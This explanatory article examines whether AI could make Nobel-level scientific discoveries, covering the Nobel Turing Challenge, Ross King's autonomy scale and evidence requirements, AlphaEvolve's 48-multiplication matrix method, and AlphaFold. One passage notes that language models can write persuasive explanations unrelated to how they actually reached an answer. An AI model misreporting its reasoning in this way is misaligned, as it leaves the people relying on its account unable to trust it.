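# Fully automated scientific discovery and whether an AI could earn a major science prize

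## What a prize-level discovery by an AI would be

In fully automated scientific discovery, a machine goes from a hypothesis to a tested conclusion without human help. Computer scientists have tried to automate parts of science since the 1960s, when a group at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. For most of the time since then, whether a machine could do work good enough for a Nobel Prize was a question about the distant future.

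The question became practical in 2026, when AI systems, some working with a mathematician and some largely without one, produced proofs of famous open problems in a form that a computer can check step by step. The best known is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. These proofs cannot win a machine a Nobel Prize, because there is no Nobel in mathematics and only living people, organizations and institutions are eligible for the prizes that exist, as Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reported in October 2025. Prize announcements therefore won't show whether a machine has reached the standard. Judging that requires an account of what a discovery consists of and which parts the machine would have to do.

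### The steps of a discovery

In a scientific discovery, somebody chooses a question and forms a hypothesis, meaning a possible answer definite enough to turn out wrong. They design a test that would come out differently if the hypothesis were wrong. Somebody then carries out the test, interprets the result and revises the hypothesis, usually many times. At some point somebody also has to recognise what the result means, which can go well beyond the original question.

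How much each step matters varies from one discovery to the next. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the biologist and AI researcher Hiroaki Kitano (2021) uses two Nobel-winning cases to argue that discovery is largely a matter of search. Shinya Yamanaka set out to turn ordinary body cells back into something like stem cells, and he knew why that would be useful in medicine. He searched for candidate genes by computer, then narrowed them down at the bench until four were enough. The discovery of plastics that conduct electricity began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical and got a thin film. Shirakawa noticed, worked out how to make the film reliably, and later, with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger, found the conditions under which such a material conducts.

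Kitano thinks a machine may one day be well suited to a search like Yamanaka's, and that seems right. Shirakawa's case is harder. Kitano treats the intern's mistake as a random step that took the search outside its usual range. A robot can take many such steps, but most wrong concentrations presumably produce nothing of interest, and the discovery depended on someone noticing that this result was interesting.

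Interpreting results is also difficult. Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who has built robot scientists for two decades, points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that when a result contradicts a prediction, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the instrument may also have failed, the sample may be contaminated, or the analysis may contain an error. Working out which of these happened is part of the science. In August 2026, King judged that existing systems mostly operate in domains, and with instruments and objectives, that people picked for them, and that they rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. Machines have made the most progress on the steps between choosing a question and recognizing what the answer is worth, and a claim of machine discovery is easiest to attack over who did those two things.

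### Some terms

Many recent systems are built on a language model, an AI trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code and plans. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as search, code or laboratory software. In a closed loop, the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it. A self-driving laboratory is automated equipment that runs experiments in a closed loop, within a range that people set.

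An evaluator is a program or procedure that scores candidate answers, so that a machine can try huge numbers of them and keep the better ones. In the board game Go, the rules determine the winner instantly, while in biology, scoring a single hypothesis may take months in a laboratory. Mathematics has formal proofs, which are written so that a computer can check every step, usually in a language called Lean. The checker is a nearly ideal evaluator because it either accepts a proof or rejects it. Having such an evaluator is probably a large part of why the most famous AI results of 2026 came from mathematics and not from medicine.

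An AI scientist is a system that combines hypothesis, experiment or computation, interpretation and revision in one process, and King wants to reserve the term for such systems. A program that only predicts does not qualify, however good its predictions, because people gave it the problem, the training data and the measure of success. A language model does not qualify merely by writing a research paper.

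### Three different achievements

Headlines about AI and the Nobel Prize tend to run together three achievements that have little to do with one another.

People can win a prize for building an AI tool. Half of the 2024 chemistry Nobel, for example, went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

In an AI-assisted discovery, people set the question and judge the answer, and an AI does some of the steps in between. In one early example, IBM's Watson searched the scientific literature for cancer researchers in Texas and helped them find new modification sites on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Prizes for this kind of work already exist. Research Information's *Nature Awards launches “AI for Discovery” research prize* describes one for research teams that use AI on problems in health, sustainability and manufacturing.

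In autonomous discovery, the AI carries out the decisive steps itself. The usual example is Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses about what the genes do, chose experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, and ran them.

Adam's findings were modest, and people disagree about whether it was autonomous. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Kitano, writing in 2021 about Adam and its successor Eve, called them highly automated but not autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the process in detail. The two men seem to agree on what the robot did, but they disagree about whether an autonomous machine has to choose the problem itself. King's later scale treats autonomy as a matter of degree, graded from 0 to 5.

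The Riemann proof does not fit neatly into either assisted or autonomous discovery. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting where two ideas might work together, and credits Anthropic's language model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In its endorsement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the Lean community congratulates "him". By the definitions above, this is an AI-assisted discovery, because a person chose the problem and steered the work. But one of the deciding ideas seems to have come from Claude, so "assisted" understates its role.

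### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The Nobel Turing Challenge is the best-known attempt to make prize-level discovery by machines a research goal. It goes back to Kitano's *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016), which proposed building an AI system that could make major biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize "and far beyond". Kitano wrote that science as people practise it was stuck at the level of a cottage industry.

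Kitano based his case on the limits of the human mind in biology. Biomedical researchers publish more than a million papers a year, more than anyone can read. The papers also leave things out. His example is a sentence reporting that a protein complex leaves the cell nucleus with the help of another protein. It does not give the destination, so readers fill the gap differently, depending on what they know. Doctors and biologists sort diseases into categories that are too coarse, and he cites a survey of rare diseases in which almost 40 percent of patients were first misdiagnosed. Words and symbols bias thinking because the divisions in language do not match those in biology. When a few reports contradict the majority, it is hard to tell errors from early evidence of something new.

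Taken alone, most of this is an argument for better reading software. Kitano went further and argued that a machine could make discoveries. Scientists kept asking him whether an AI could have the intuition to ask the right questions. He answered that the right question matters mainly because time and money are short. A machine that could quickly generate and test every logically possible hypothesis would have much less need to guess well. In 2021 he added a reason to expect such a machine to do better than people. A researcher who always pursues the hypothesis with the highest expected importance will never work through a run of dull results, and some major discoveries may come only after one.

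Kitano answered the objection that brute force is hopeless in so large a space by noting that experts had once said the same about chess. But he also explained how science differs from a game. Go has a finite number of positions, about 10¹⁷⁰, and a player can describe each one exactly. The space of hypotheses has no such boundary, the scientific record is full of mistakes, and testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment. He therefore proposed starting with one narrow kind of hypothesis, about which molecular mechanisms underlie a biological process, and automating the tests. Testing still looks like the weak point. King, who shares the goal, warns that a million agents producing hypotheses could create a bottleneck at verification instead of speeding science up.

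Kitano had run a similar campaign before. He helped to found RoboCup, which since 1997 has worked toward a team of humanoid robots able to beat the reigning football World Cup winners by 2050. RoboCup was also meant to produce useful technology along the way. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that grew largely out of Cornell University's RoboCup team, became part of Amazon in 2012, and robots from RoboCup's rescue league went into the ruins of the World Trade Center. The new challenge also has a 2050 deadline and a goal that anyone can understand but that is far enough off to seem outrageous, and it too is expected to produce useful results before the goal is reached.

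Kitano's debt to Alan Turing is less straightforward. In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a machine succeeds if its written conversation passes for a person's. Kitano's 2016 article contrasted his proposal with that test, because he wanted machines with superhuman abilities, not humanlike chat. By 2021 the Challenge had Turing's name in its title. Kitano had adopted the idea of indistinguishability, in a variant by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum that tests whether a machine can pass for an expert in a field. He mentioned Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously without having met its author. A developer could give an AI scientist a name and a researcher's identification number and let it publish. Kitano would consider the Challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to watch for confusion about who its candidates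 were.

King puts less weight on imitation. He argues that science has a stronger test than Turing's, because a finding has to survive experiment, replication or formal proof no matter who or what produced it.

In February 2020, between Kitano's two papers, Yolanda Gil, Kitano and King chaired a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The participants formulated the grand challenge there, according to the computer scientist Carla Gomes, who took part and recalled it in AFOSR's *AI for Humanity* (2023), the programme of a US Air Force research panel. The institute group's wording, quoted in University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024), sets 2050 as the date by which AI systems should be making Nobel-quality discoveries "highly autonomously" and at least as well as the leading human researchers. Kitano's 2021 paper gave the Challenge its fullest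 statement and split it into two goals. The first is an AI scientist that does research highly autonomously and makes discoveries at scale. The second is an AI scientist that can choose its research topics strategically and explain to others the value, methods, reasoning and social implications of its findings. The biomedical focus of 2016 remained as a starting point, but the Challenge now covered science in general.

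Descriptions of the Challenge differ on how much autonomy it requires. In his mission statement, Kitano describes machines doing research "autonomously", without a qualifier. Ayodeji Coker, speaking for the US Office of Naval Research Global, which helped to fund the effort, allows in *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* for AI scientists that make their discoveries in collaboration with human ones. The Riemann proof might meet Coker's standard for autonomy, but it doesn't meet Kitano's.

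Kitano and King do agree about the prize itself. Kitano called winning it a "symbolic target", meant to show the level of discovery he had in mind and to provoke some argument. He wants a machine that keeps making discoveries, and a single one, however brilliant, would not be enough. King likewise says that the standard is work of comparable importance, whether or not it wins a prize, and that nobody should declare the Challenge met because of one striking demonstration. He sees scientific ability as a continuum, from routine work to the rare capacity to transform a field. The Nobel Prize is useful because it marks a level on that continuum that nearly everyone already recognises.

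### What a claimant must show

King lists nine dimensions for judging a candidate for the Challenge. Some of them, such as efficiency, safety and the ability to move to new fields, describe a system more than any one discovery. Anyone who claims that an AI has made a particular prize-level discovery must show five things.

For a discovery to count as an AI's prize-level work, it has to be clear which steps the AI did and which people did, preferably from a complete log of every human intervention. The result has to be correct, as shown by independent experiment, observation or proof. It also has to be new, not something the AI retrieved from published work, and it has to be important. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have great impact and open a door to further understanding. Finally, the AI has to deserve the credit,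 which for King means that the discovery would probably not have happened without its contribution.

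## Measuring how much of a discovery was the machine's

The machine's share of the work is the hardest thing a claimant must show to state in a form that others can compare. King proposes a single scale for measuring it, to replace several overlapping schemes.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone explicitly requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
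| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or optimising a function that people specify | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow autonomy | Joins several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a fixed question and range | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
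| 4: research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions, tests its own hypotheses and reports conclusions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes | Take no part in the discovery process |

The levels describe only how much people intervene. King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from how well a system performs, how often and how badly it errs, how important its discoveries are, and several other things. A level 3 system may find something important within the range that people gave it, while a level 5 system may choose its own problem and produce something trivial or false. A very capable system may also get a low level because a laboratory supervises it closely for legal or safety reasons. King would assign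 the level from the interventions that people actually made, so the same system could get a different level on another project.

Even as a measure of autonomy alone, a single number leaves out a lot. At level 3, people specify the objective, which can take a minute if it is a famous open problem with an obvious score, or years if nobody knows what to measure. AlphaFold, which does one bounded task, would presumably be at level 1, below any self-driving laboratory that has improved a chemical reaction by a few per cent. A project can also be at different levels for different steps, with people picking the question and judging the answer while the machine does everything in between.

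### What would count as evidence

King sets seven requirements for the Nobel Turing Challenge: novelty, a causal contribution by the machine, documented autonomy, compelling evidence, independent verification, faithful communication, and repeatability across problems. He gives no pass marks but describes what would count as strong evidence.

To support a claim of novelty, researchers have to search papers, preprints, patents, databases and whatever else the system could consult. Recombining known facts can count if the combination changed what people could predict, explain or do. The case is much stronger if the researchers record the question, the available information, the system's configuration and their own contributions before anyone knows the result, because they can't then change their account to fit it.

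Evidence of a causal contribution has to link the system to a deciding step, such as the essential hypothesis, the design of the decisive experiment or proof, or the central interpretation. Documented autonomy requires a complete log of what people did, sorted by importance, because a plain count of interventions would treat replacing a reagent bottle the same as supplying the key idea. King asks for a "high" level of autonomy but gives no number, so it is unclear whether a level 3 system with an important discovery would qualify.

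Compelling evidence and independent verification are separate requirements. Compelling evidence concerns the original work, which needs sound experiments, good measurements, an analysis that fits the question, and a claim no broader than the data support. Verification must come from someone else with a sufficiently different setup. A second laboratory that runs the same software on the same robots may reproduce the same hidden defect, so King wants replications to vary the instruments, operators, materials and analysis. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify a result. Approval from another language model is not enough for either experiments or proofs.

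Faithful communication means stating the limits of a result and accurately describing the reasoning behind it. Language models can fail at this by writing a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how they reached the answer. King borrows a test from the AI pioneer Donald Michie, which is that people who learn from the machine's explanation should do better than they could by studying the data alone. In a 2018 experiment of this kind by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, participants could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply the definition that a learning program had found.

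Repeatability across problems asks for further discoveries from the same system, without months of expert re-engineering for each one.

### Two counterfactual tests

A useful log would record which person or AI system selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, dealt with failures, chose the analysis, interpreted the result and formulated the claim. This is much more informative than an autonomy level, but it doesn't show which steps mattered. One way to find out is to ask, for each party, whether the result would exist without it.

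Two questions help to judge the machine's share of a discovery. The first is whether a competent group with ordinary software would have reached the result at about the same time. If so, the machine did little more than save labour. King makes this test part of his rule for giving an AI credit. The second is whether other competent researchers would have reached the result with the same machine. If so, the original team's work was necessary but ordinary, and the deciding contribution was probably the machine's. If not, someone on the team supplied an insight, and the machine deserves at most joint credit.

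Almost any discovery would come eventually, so both tests need a time limit, perhaps ten years. Nobody can rerun history, but there are partial substitutes. Developers can switch off parts of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Other researchers can give the same problem to the same system with less guidance. How long a problem has gone unsolved is also evidence, though weak if few people tried to solve it. Removing the people does not always make the results worse. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

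### A worked example: AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is old by the standards of late 2026. It is a convenient case because its developers described it in detail and other researchers have had eighteen months to work on its results.

AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves computer programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve puts a program from its database into a prompt, along with a few others as inspiration, and a language model replies with an edit. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, the result goes back into the database, and the cycle repeats. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. Two of Google's Gemini models write the edits, a fast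 one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. A mistaken edit does little harm because it scores badly, however plausible it looks.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The method works for matrices whose entries may be complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both scales takes 7 × 7 = 49.

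Saving one multiplication matters because a programmer can apply the method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix. If the 4×4 case takes r multiplications, the work of multiplying two n×n matrices grows as n to the power log₄ r. That exponent is about 2.807 for r = 49 and 2.792 for r = 48.

A matrix multiplication method of this kind is a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of one matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the other's, and weighted sums of the products then give the answer. Finding a short list is very hard, but checking one takes 4,096 small sums. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for the list, rather than writing the list itself. The standard program it started from begins with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program to add random noise, vary one of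 its settings in cycles, and penalise weights that strayed from whole or half numbers. A new function named "hallucinate" replaced some values at random to widen the search. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the weights so that an approximate answer could not pass as exact.

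People chose the problem, which DeepMind had already attacked in 2022 with a more specialised system, AlphaTensor. People had also turned it into a search for short lists of products, an idea that goes back to Strassen. The DeepMind team wrote the evaluator and the starting program, and asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt. AlphaEvolve designed the search method and wrote the programs that carried it out. The score was itself the result, so it needed little interpretation. People then recognised that 48 multiplications was worth announcing, which took little insight because the record had stood at 49 for half a century.

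Novikov and colleagues divide the work in the same way, with a person defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?". This looks like level 3 on King's scale, since the machine ran a closed loop within a fixed question, but someone could argue for level 1, whose examples include optimising a specified function. The step-by-step account is the same either way, which is a good reason to prefer it to the scale.

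Without the machine, the result would probably not have appeared in 2025. Specialists had tried custom search programs, and AlphaTensor had beaten 49 multiplications only in arithmetic with two elements, 0 and 1, where it needed 47. Noise, cyclic settings and penalties are standard tricks in machine learning, so a patient engineer might have found the right combination, but nobody had. Novikov and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. One version had no evolution, so the language model was given the same starting program every time. Another used only a small model to write the edits. On average over all the matrix problems they tried, each version did worse than the full system. These tests show that the removed parts improved the system's results, but they don't compare the system with people.

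Other people with access to the system would probably have reached the same result, because the problem was famous and the way to score solutions was obvious. This is less clear for other AlphaEvolve results. The team also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and most of the discoveries there came from problems that the mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested. They also advised on how to present the problems to the system, and without them the team might have chosen worse problems or framed them badly.

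The effort needed to frame a problem varies enormously. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the team could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that subject experts using the system on their own problems spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions. Both groups would count on King's scale as people who "specify the objective".

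### What has happened to the 48 since

Critics objected to the wording of the claim, which people wrote. Novikov and colleagues wrote that multiplying 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications had been an open problem for 56 years in ordinary number systems, such as the real or complex numbers. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* calls this misleading, because a method published by Shmuel Winograd in 1968 already needed only 48. The blog cp4space (2022) had described that method and its limitation three years before AlphaEvolve. The method works only where the order of multiplication makes no difference, as with ordinary numbers. Blocks of a larger matrix are themselves matrices, and their order does matter, so Winograd's method can't be reused on them. The white paper mentions this in a footnote. The record is real, but it is narrower than "the fewest multiplications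 for a 4×4 matrix", and a reader who skipped the footnote could easily miss that.

People then improved the method. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Their first version needed 315 additions and other simple operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) cut that to 204. Whether the method is useful in practice depends on this number. Counting leading terms only, the 204-operation version overtakes a comparable 49-multiplication method once the matrices have about 24 million rows. A further variant, which re-encodes the matrices first, overtakes its own Strassen-type counterpart at about 4,500 rows.

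The count of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices is still the best known in Université de Lille's catalogue of matrix methods, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets 47 as an open challenge. For very large matrices, however, AlphaEvolve's exponent was never the record, since purely theoretical methods had reached about 2.37 long before. An unreleased OpenAI model has now beaten those methods with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Shpilka (2026) explains for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A manuscript that OpenAI posted in November contains an argument that no method can go lower, but the company says outside researchers still have to check it, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). Even if the argument holds, it would show only that a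 4×4 matrix needs at least 12 multiplications, so whether 47 is possible would remain unknown.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, built on the same principle as AlphaEvolve, that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. AlphaEvolve's results may therefore have depended on having a system of this kind, but not much on which one.

### Counting the failures

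The 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices was one of many attempts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of 54 matrix sizes, matched it for 38, and fell short on 2. On the 50-odd mathematical problems, it improved on the best known result in about 20 percent of cases and matched it in about 75 percent, and many of the matched results may be impossible to improve. These figures strengthen the claim because they show that the success was not a fluke, which readers could not have judged from the 4×4 case alone.

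How much the failures matter depends on how people check the result. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses about a disease, of which 10 are true, and a laboratory tests each one once. The test detects a true hypothesis 80 percent of the time and wrongly passes a false one 5 percent of the time. It will confirm about 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, so a "confirmed" hypothesis has roughly a one in seven chance of being true. Anyone who saw only one success would think the odds were far better. King argues more generally that the evidence for a finding must include the whole search, not just the final analysis. The remedy is to test the confirmed hypotheses again with new data.

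A formal proof, by contrast, is equally correct whether it came from the first attempt or the four-thousandth, so the success rate measures the system's ability rather than the proof's reliability. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's published mathematics forms 375 series of manuscripts from about 4,000 questions, or roughly one in eleven. Solving one open problem in eleven is extraordinary, but a system with that record cannot solve whichever problem it is given. 凤凰网 also reports an average of about three hours of computing for each selected result, which excludes the time spent on questions that yielded nothing.

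If people compile a list of good questions and later pick the important answers from the output, they have done the first and last steps of the discovery, even if no one intervened in between. A claim of automated discovery should therefore state how many problems the system tried, who chose them and by what rule, how many attempts each one got, and who picked the successes.

### A log that outsiders can check

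Nearly everything so far depends on records that only the developer has. King lists what researchers should keep: the identity and version of each model, the prompts, the documents it retrieved, the programs it wrote, its intermediate hypotheses and outputs, the alternatives it rejected, every change people made, and the checks they ran. The detail should match the stakes, so correcting spelling needs less documentation than producing the central idea. He also wants institutions to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

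With such a log, an outsider could check whether the system had simply found the answer in the documents it retrieved. They could read the prompts for hints, since a sentence like "try an approach from number theory" may contain the whole discovery. They could count the failed runs. They could also rerun the decisive part without the human hints, which is about as close as anyone can get to the second counterfactual test.

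A record of commands is not enough for laboratory work, because a robot may log that it dispensed 100 microlitres when a blockage stopped most of the liquid. King therefore wants evidence of what physically happened, such as a balance reading or an image. The log should also include failed experiments and null results, because they are needed to calculate the success rate and show whether people stepped in to rescue a run.

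Novikov and colleagues published the 48-multiplication method, so anyone can check that it is correct. They also published every change between the starting program and the evolved one, which shows what the machine added. These records leave out the edits that led nowhere and the conversations in which the team decided what to try. No log will be complete, because a developer can record which documents a language model looked up during a project, but not which of the millions of texts in its training data led to an idea.

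## AlphaFold and the 2024 Nobel Prizes

People who say that an AI has already won a Nobel Prize usually mean AlphaFold. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), for example, lists the 2024 chemistry prize among AlphaFold's own achievements. This claim is easier to check than most, because DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code, the training data are public, and outsiders ran the decisive test.

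### What the committees rewarded

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the chemistry prize to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". The other half went jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, then of Google DeepMind, "for protein structure prediction". The citations, printed in the Academy's *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), name the problems the laureates worked on and do not mention AI.

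Protein design reverses structure prediction by starting with a shape and looking for a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. In 2003 Baker's group published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape that nobody had found in nature. Their program, Rosetta, joined short fragments of known structures and adjusted the sequence and the shape together to lower a calculated energy. The group then made the protein, and its measured structure agreed closely with the design.

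A day earlier the Academy had given the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions" behind machine learning with artificial neural networks. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In Hopfield's 1982 network, each unit sᵢ is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It switches on if the weighted sum of the other units, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, is above zero, and off otherwise. Hopfield defined an energy for the whole network, E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all pairs, which has the same form as the energy of a magnet. Switching unit i on changes E by −hᵢ, so a unit switches on only when that lowers the energy. The energy therefore falls until the network settles. If the weights are set so that stored pictures are at low points of the energy, a network that starts from a damaged picture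 settles into an intact one.

Hinton and his coworkers added randomness to Hopfield's network to create the Boltzmann machine, which learns to generate examples like those in its training data. In the 2000s he used a simplified version to train networks with many layers, which most researchers had thought infeasible.

Neither invention is a discovery by a machine. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the physics committee described neural networks as tools for scientists, including the physicists who analysed the data that revealed the Higgs boson. It called AlphaFold the most spectacular scientific breakthrough so far to come from such methods, and concluded that humanity had "a new item in its toolbox".

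### The problem that AlphaFold solved

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen, who won the chemistry prize in 1972, found that a protein will refold into the same shape after being unfolded. The sequence of amino acids must therefore determine the shape, so scientists could in principle predict the shape from the sequence.

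In practice, nobody could find a protein's shape by testing every possibility. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) gives the standard estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids could take on the order of 10⁴⁷ shapes. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need far longer than the age of the universe. Measuring a single structure in the laboratory takes months or years. By 2024 researchers had identified more than 200 million proteins but had measured about 200,000 structures.

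In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded a contest called CASP to measure progress in predicting protein structures. Every two years, experimenters hold back structures they have just solved, and other groups try to predict them from the sequences alone. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to their measured positions, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of "close". A score of about 90 is comparable to experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best groups were still below 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a complete redesign, reached about 90 in 2020.

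### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user gives AlphaFold 2 one amino-acid sequence. Ordinary search software looks for related proteins from other organisms in several databases, one of which contains more than two billion protein sequences. It lines them up in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often survives only when the other changes too, so columns that vary together suggest positions that touch. Biologists had been using this clue since the 1990s. The program can also use a few measured structures of related proteins, where they exist.

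*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network then uses a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, to build up information about how the two are related in space. Both tables pass through 48 successive processing blocks. In each block, patterns in the alignment update the table of pairs, and the table of pairs influences how much weight each part of the alignment gets. Earlier systems passed information from the alignment to the pairs only once.

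The team also built some geometry into the network. If position A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. The network therefore updates its entry for each pair of positions using the entries that link both to a third position, forming a triangle.

A structure module turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid's piece of the backbone as a small rigid triangle that can move and rotate freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts them step by step toward their places. It can temporarily break the chain, which is physically unrealistic but lets every part of the protein adjust at once without the rest of the chain getting in the way. The module then works out the angles of the side chains, and the whole network runs again with its own output as an extra input.

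Finally, the network gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around it will match the real structure. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the accuracy of the predictions on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than anything in the training set. Accuracy rose almost one for one with the score, with a correlation of 0.76. Biologists can therefore use the scores to judge which parts of a prediction to trust.

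### Training and results

During training, the network predicts a structure, a formula measures how far the atoms are from their measured positions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by 30 April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) said that decades of experimental work had filled the archive with about 170,000 structures. The team then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the measured structures. Training one network took about eleven days.

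At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method, with the worst-fitting 5 percent of each chain left out. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the contest's summed scores as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, Baker's group. The assessors did not yet know whose predictions they were judging. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* quotes one of them, Nick Grishin, as saying that the group behind the leading predictions was either close to solving the folding problem or had "cheated somehow".

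DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had measured. By October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. The correctness, novelty and importance of the work are therefore not in dispute, and the remaining question is how much of the achievement belongs to the machine.

### Who did what

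Hassabis chose the problem of protein folding. He heard about it from biology students at Cambridge in the 1990s and noted it down as one that AI might solve some day, according to the cell biologist James Rothman (2023) in *Starting at Go*. Hassabis started the project soon after DeepMind's Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

People also made the project's decisive choice. About six months after the 2018 contest, Hassabis concluded that the first AlphaFold would never reach atomic accuracy and had the team start again, with Jumper in charge. For the next six months to a year the new system did much worse than the old one, so a program that kept whichever version scored best would have rejected it. Hassabis and Jumper kept the new design because they believed the problem was solvable, although no score supported that judgement at the time.

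The ideas in the network were human too. Jumper (2023) explained when accepting another award that existing designs came from work on images and text, and that the Protein Data Bank was too small to teach them protein structure. The team therefore had to build its own understanding of proteins into the design. He titled his Nobel lecture *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024). DeepMind outlined its methods at CASP14 before publishing them, and Baker's group used the main ideas to build a network that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The ideas evidently mattered most, since Baker's group got that close without DeepMind's program.

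Experimenters supplied the data over several decades, and CASP's organisers supplied the test. That alone doesn't count against crediting a machine with the discovery. Kepler worked out the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations, and people still credit Kepler with the laws of planetary motion.

AlphaFold's own part was to fit its weights to the data and compute structures with them. King notes that it does not revise anything in light of new results. He doesn't assign it a level, but a single bounded task of this kind fits level 1 on his scale. Training is a loop of prediction and correction, but it is not the closed loop of level 3, in which the system chooses which experiments to run and learns something nobody knew before. AlphaFold's training mostly taught it to reproduce structures that people had already determined.

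So a program at the second-lowest level of autonomy produced what may be the most useful result in biology for a generation.

### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

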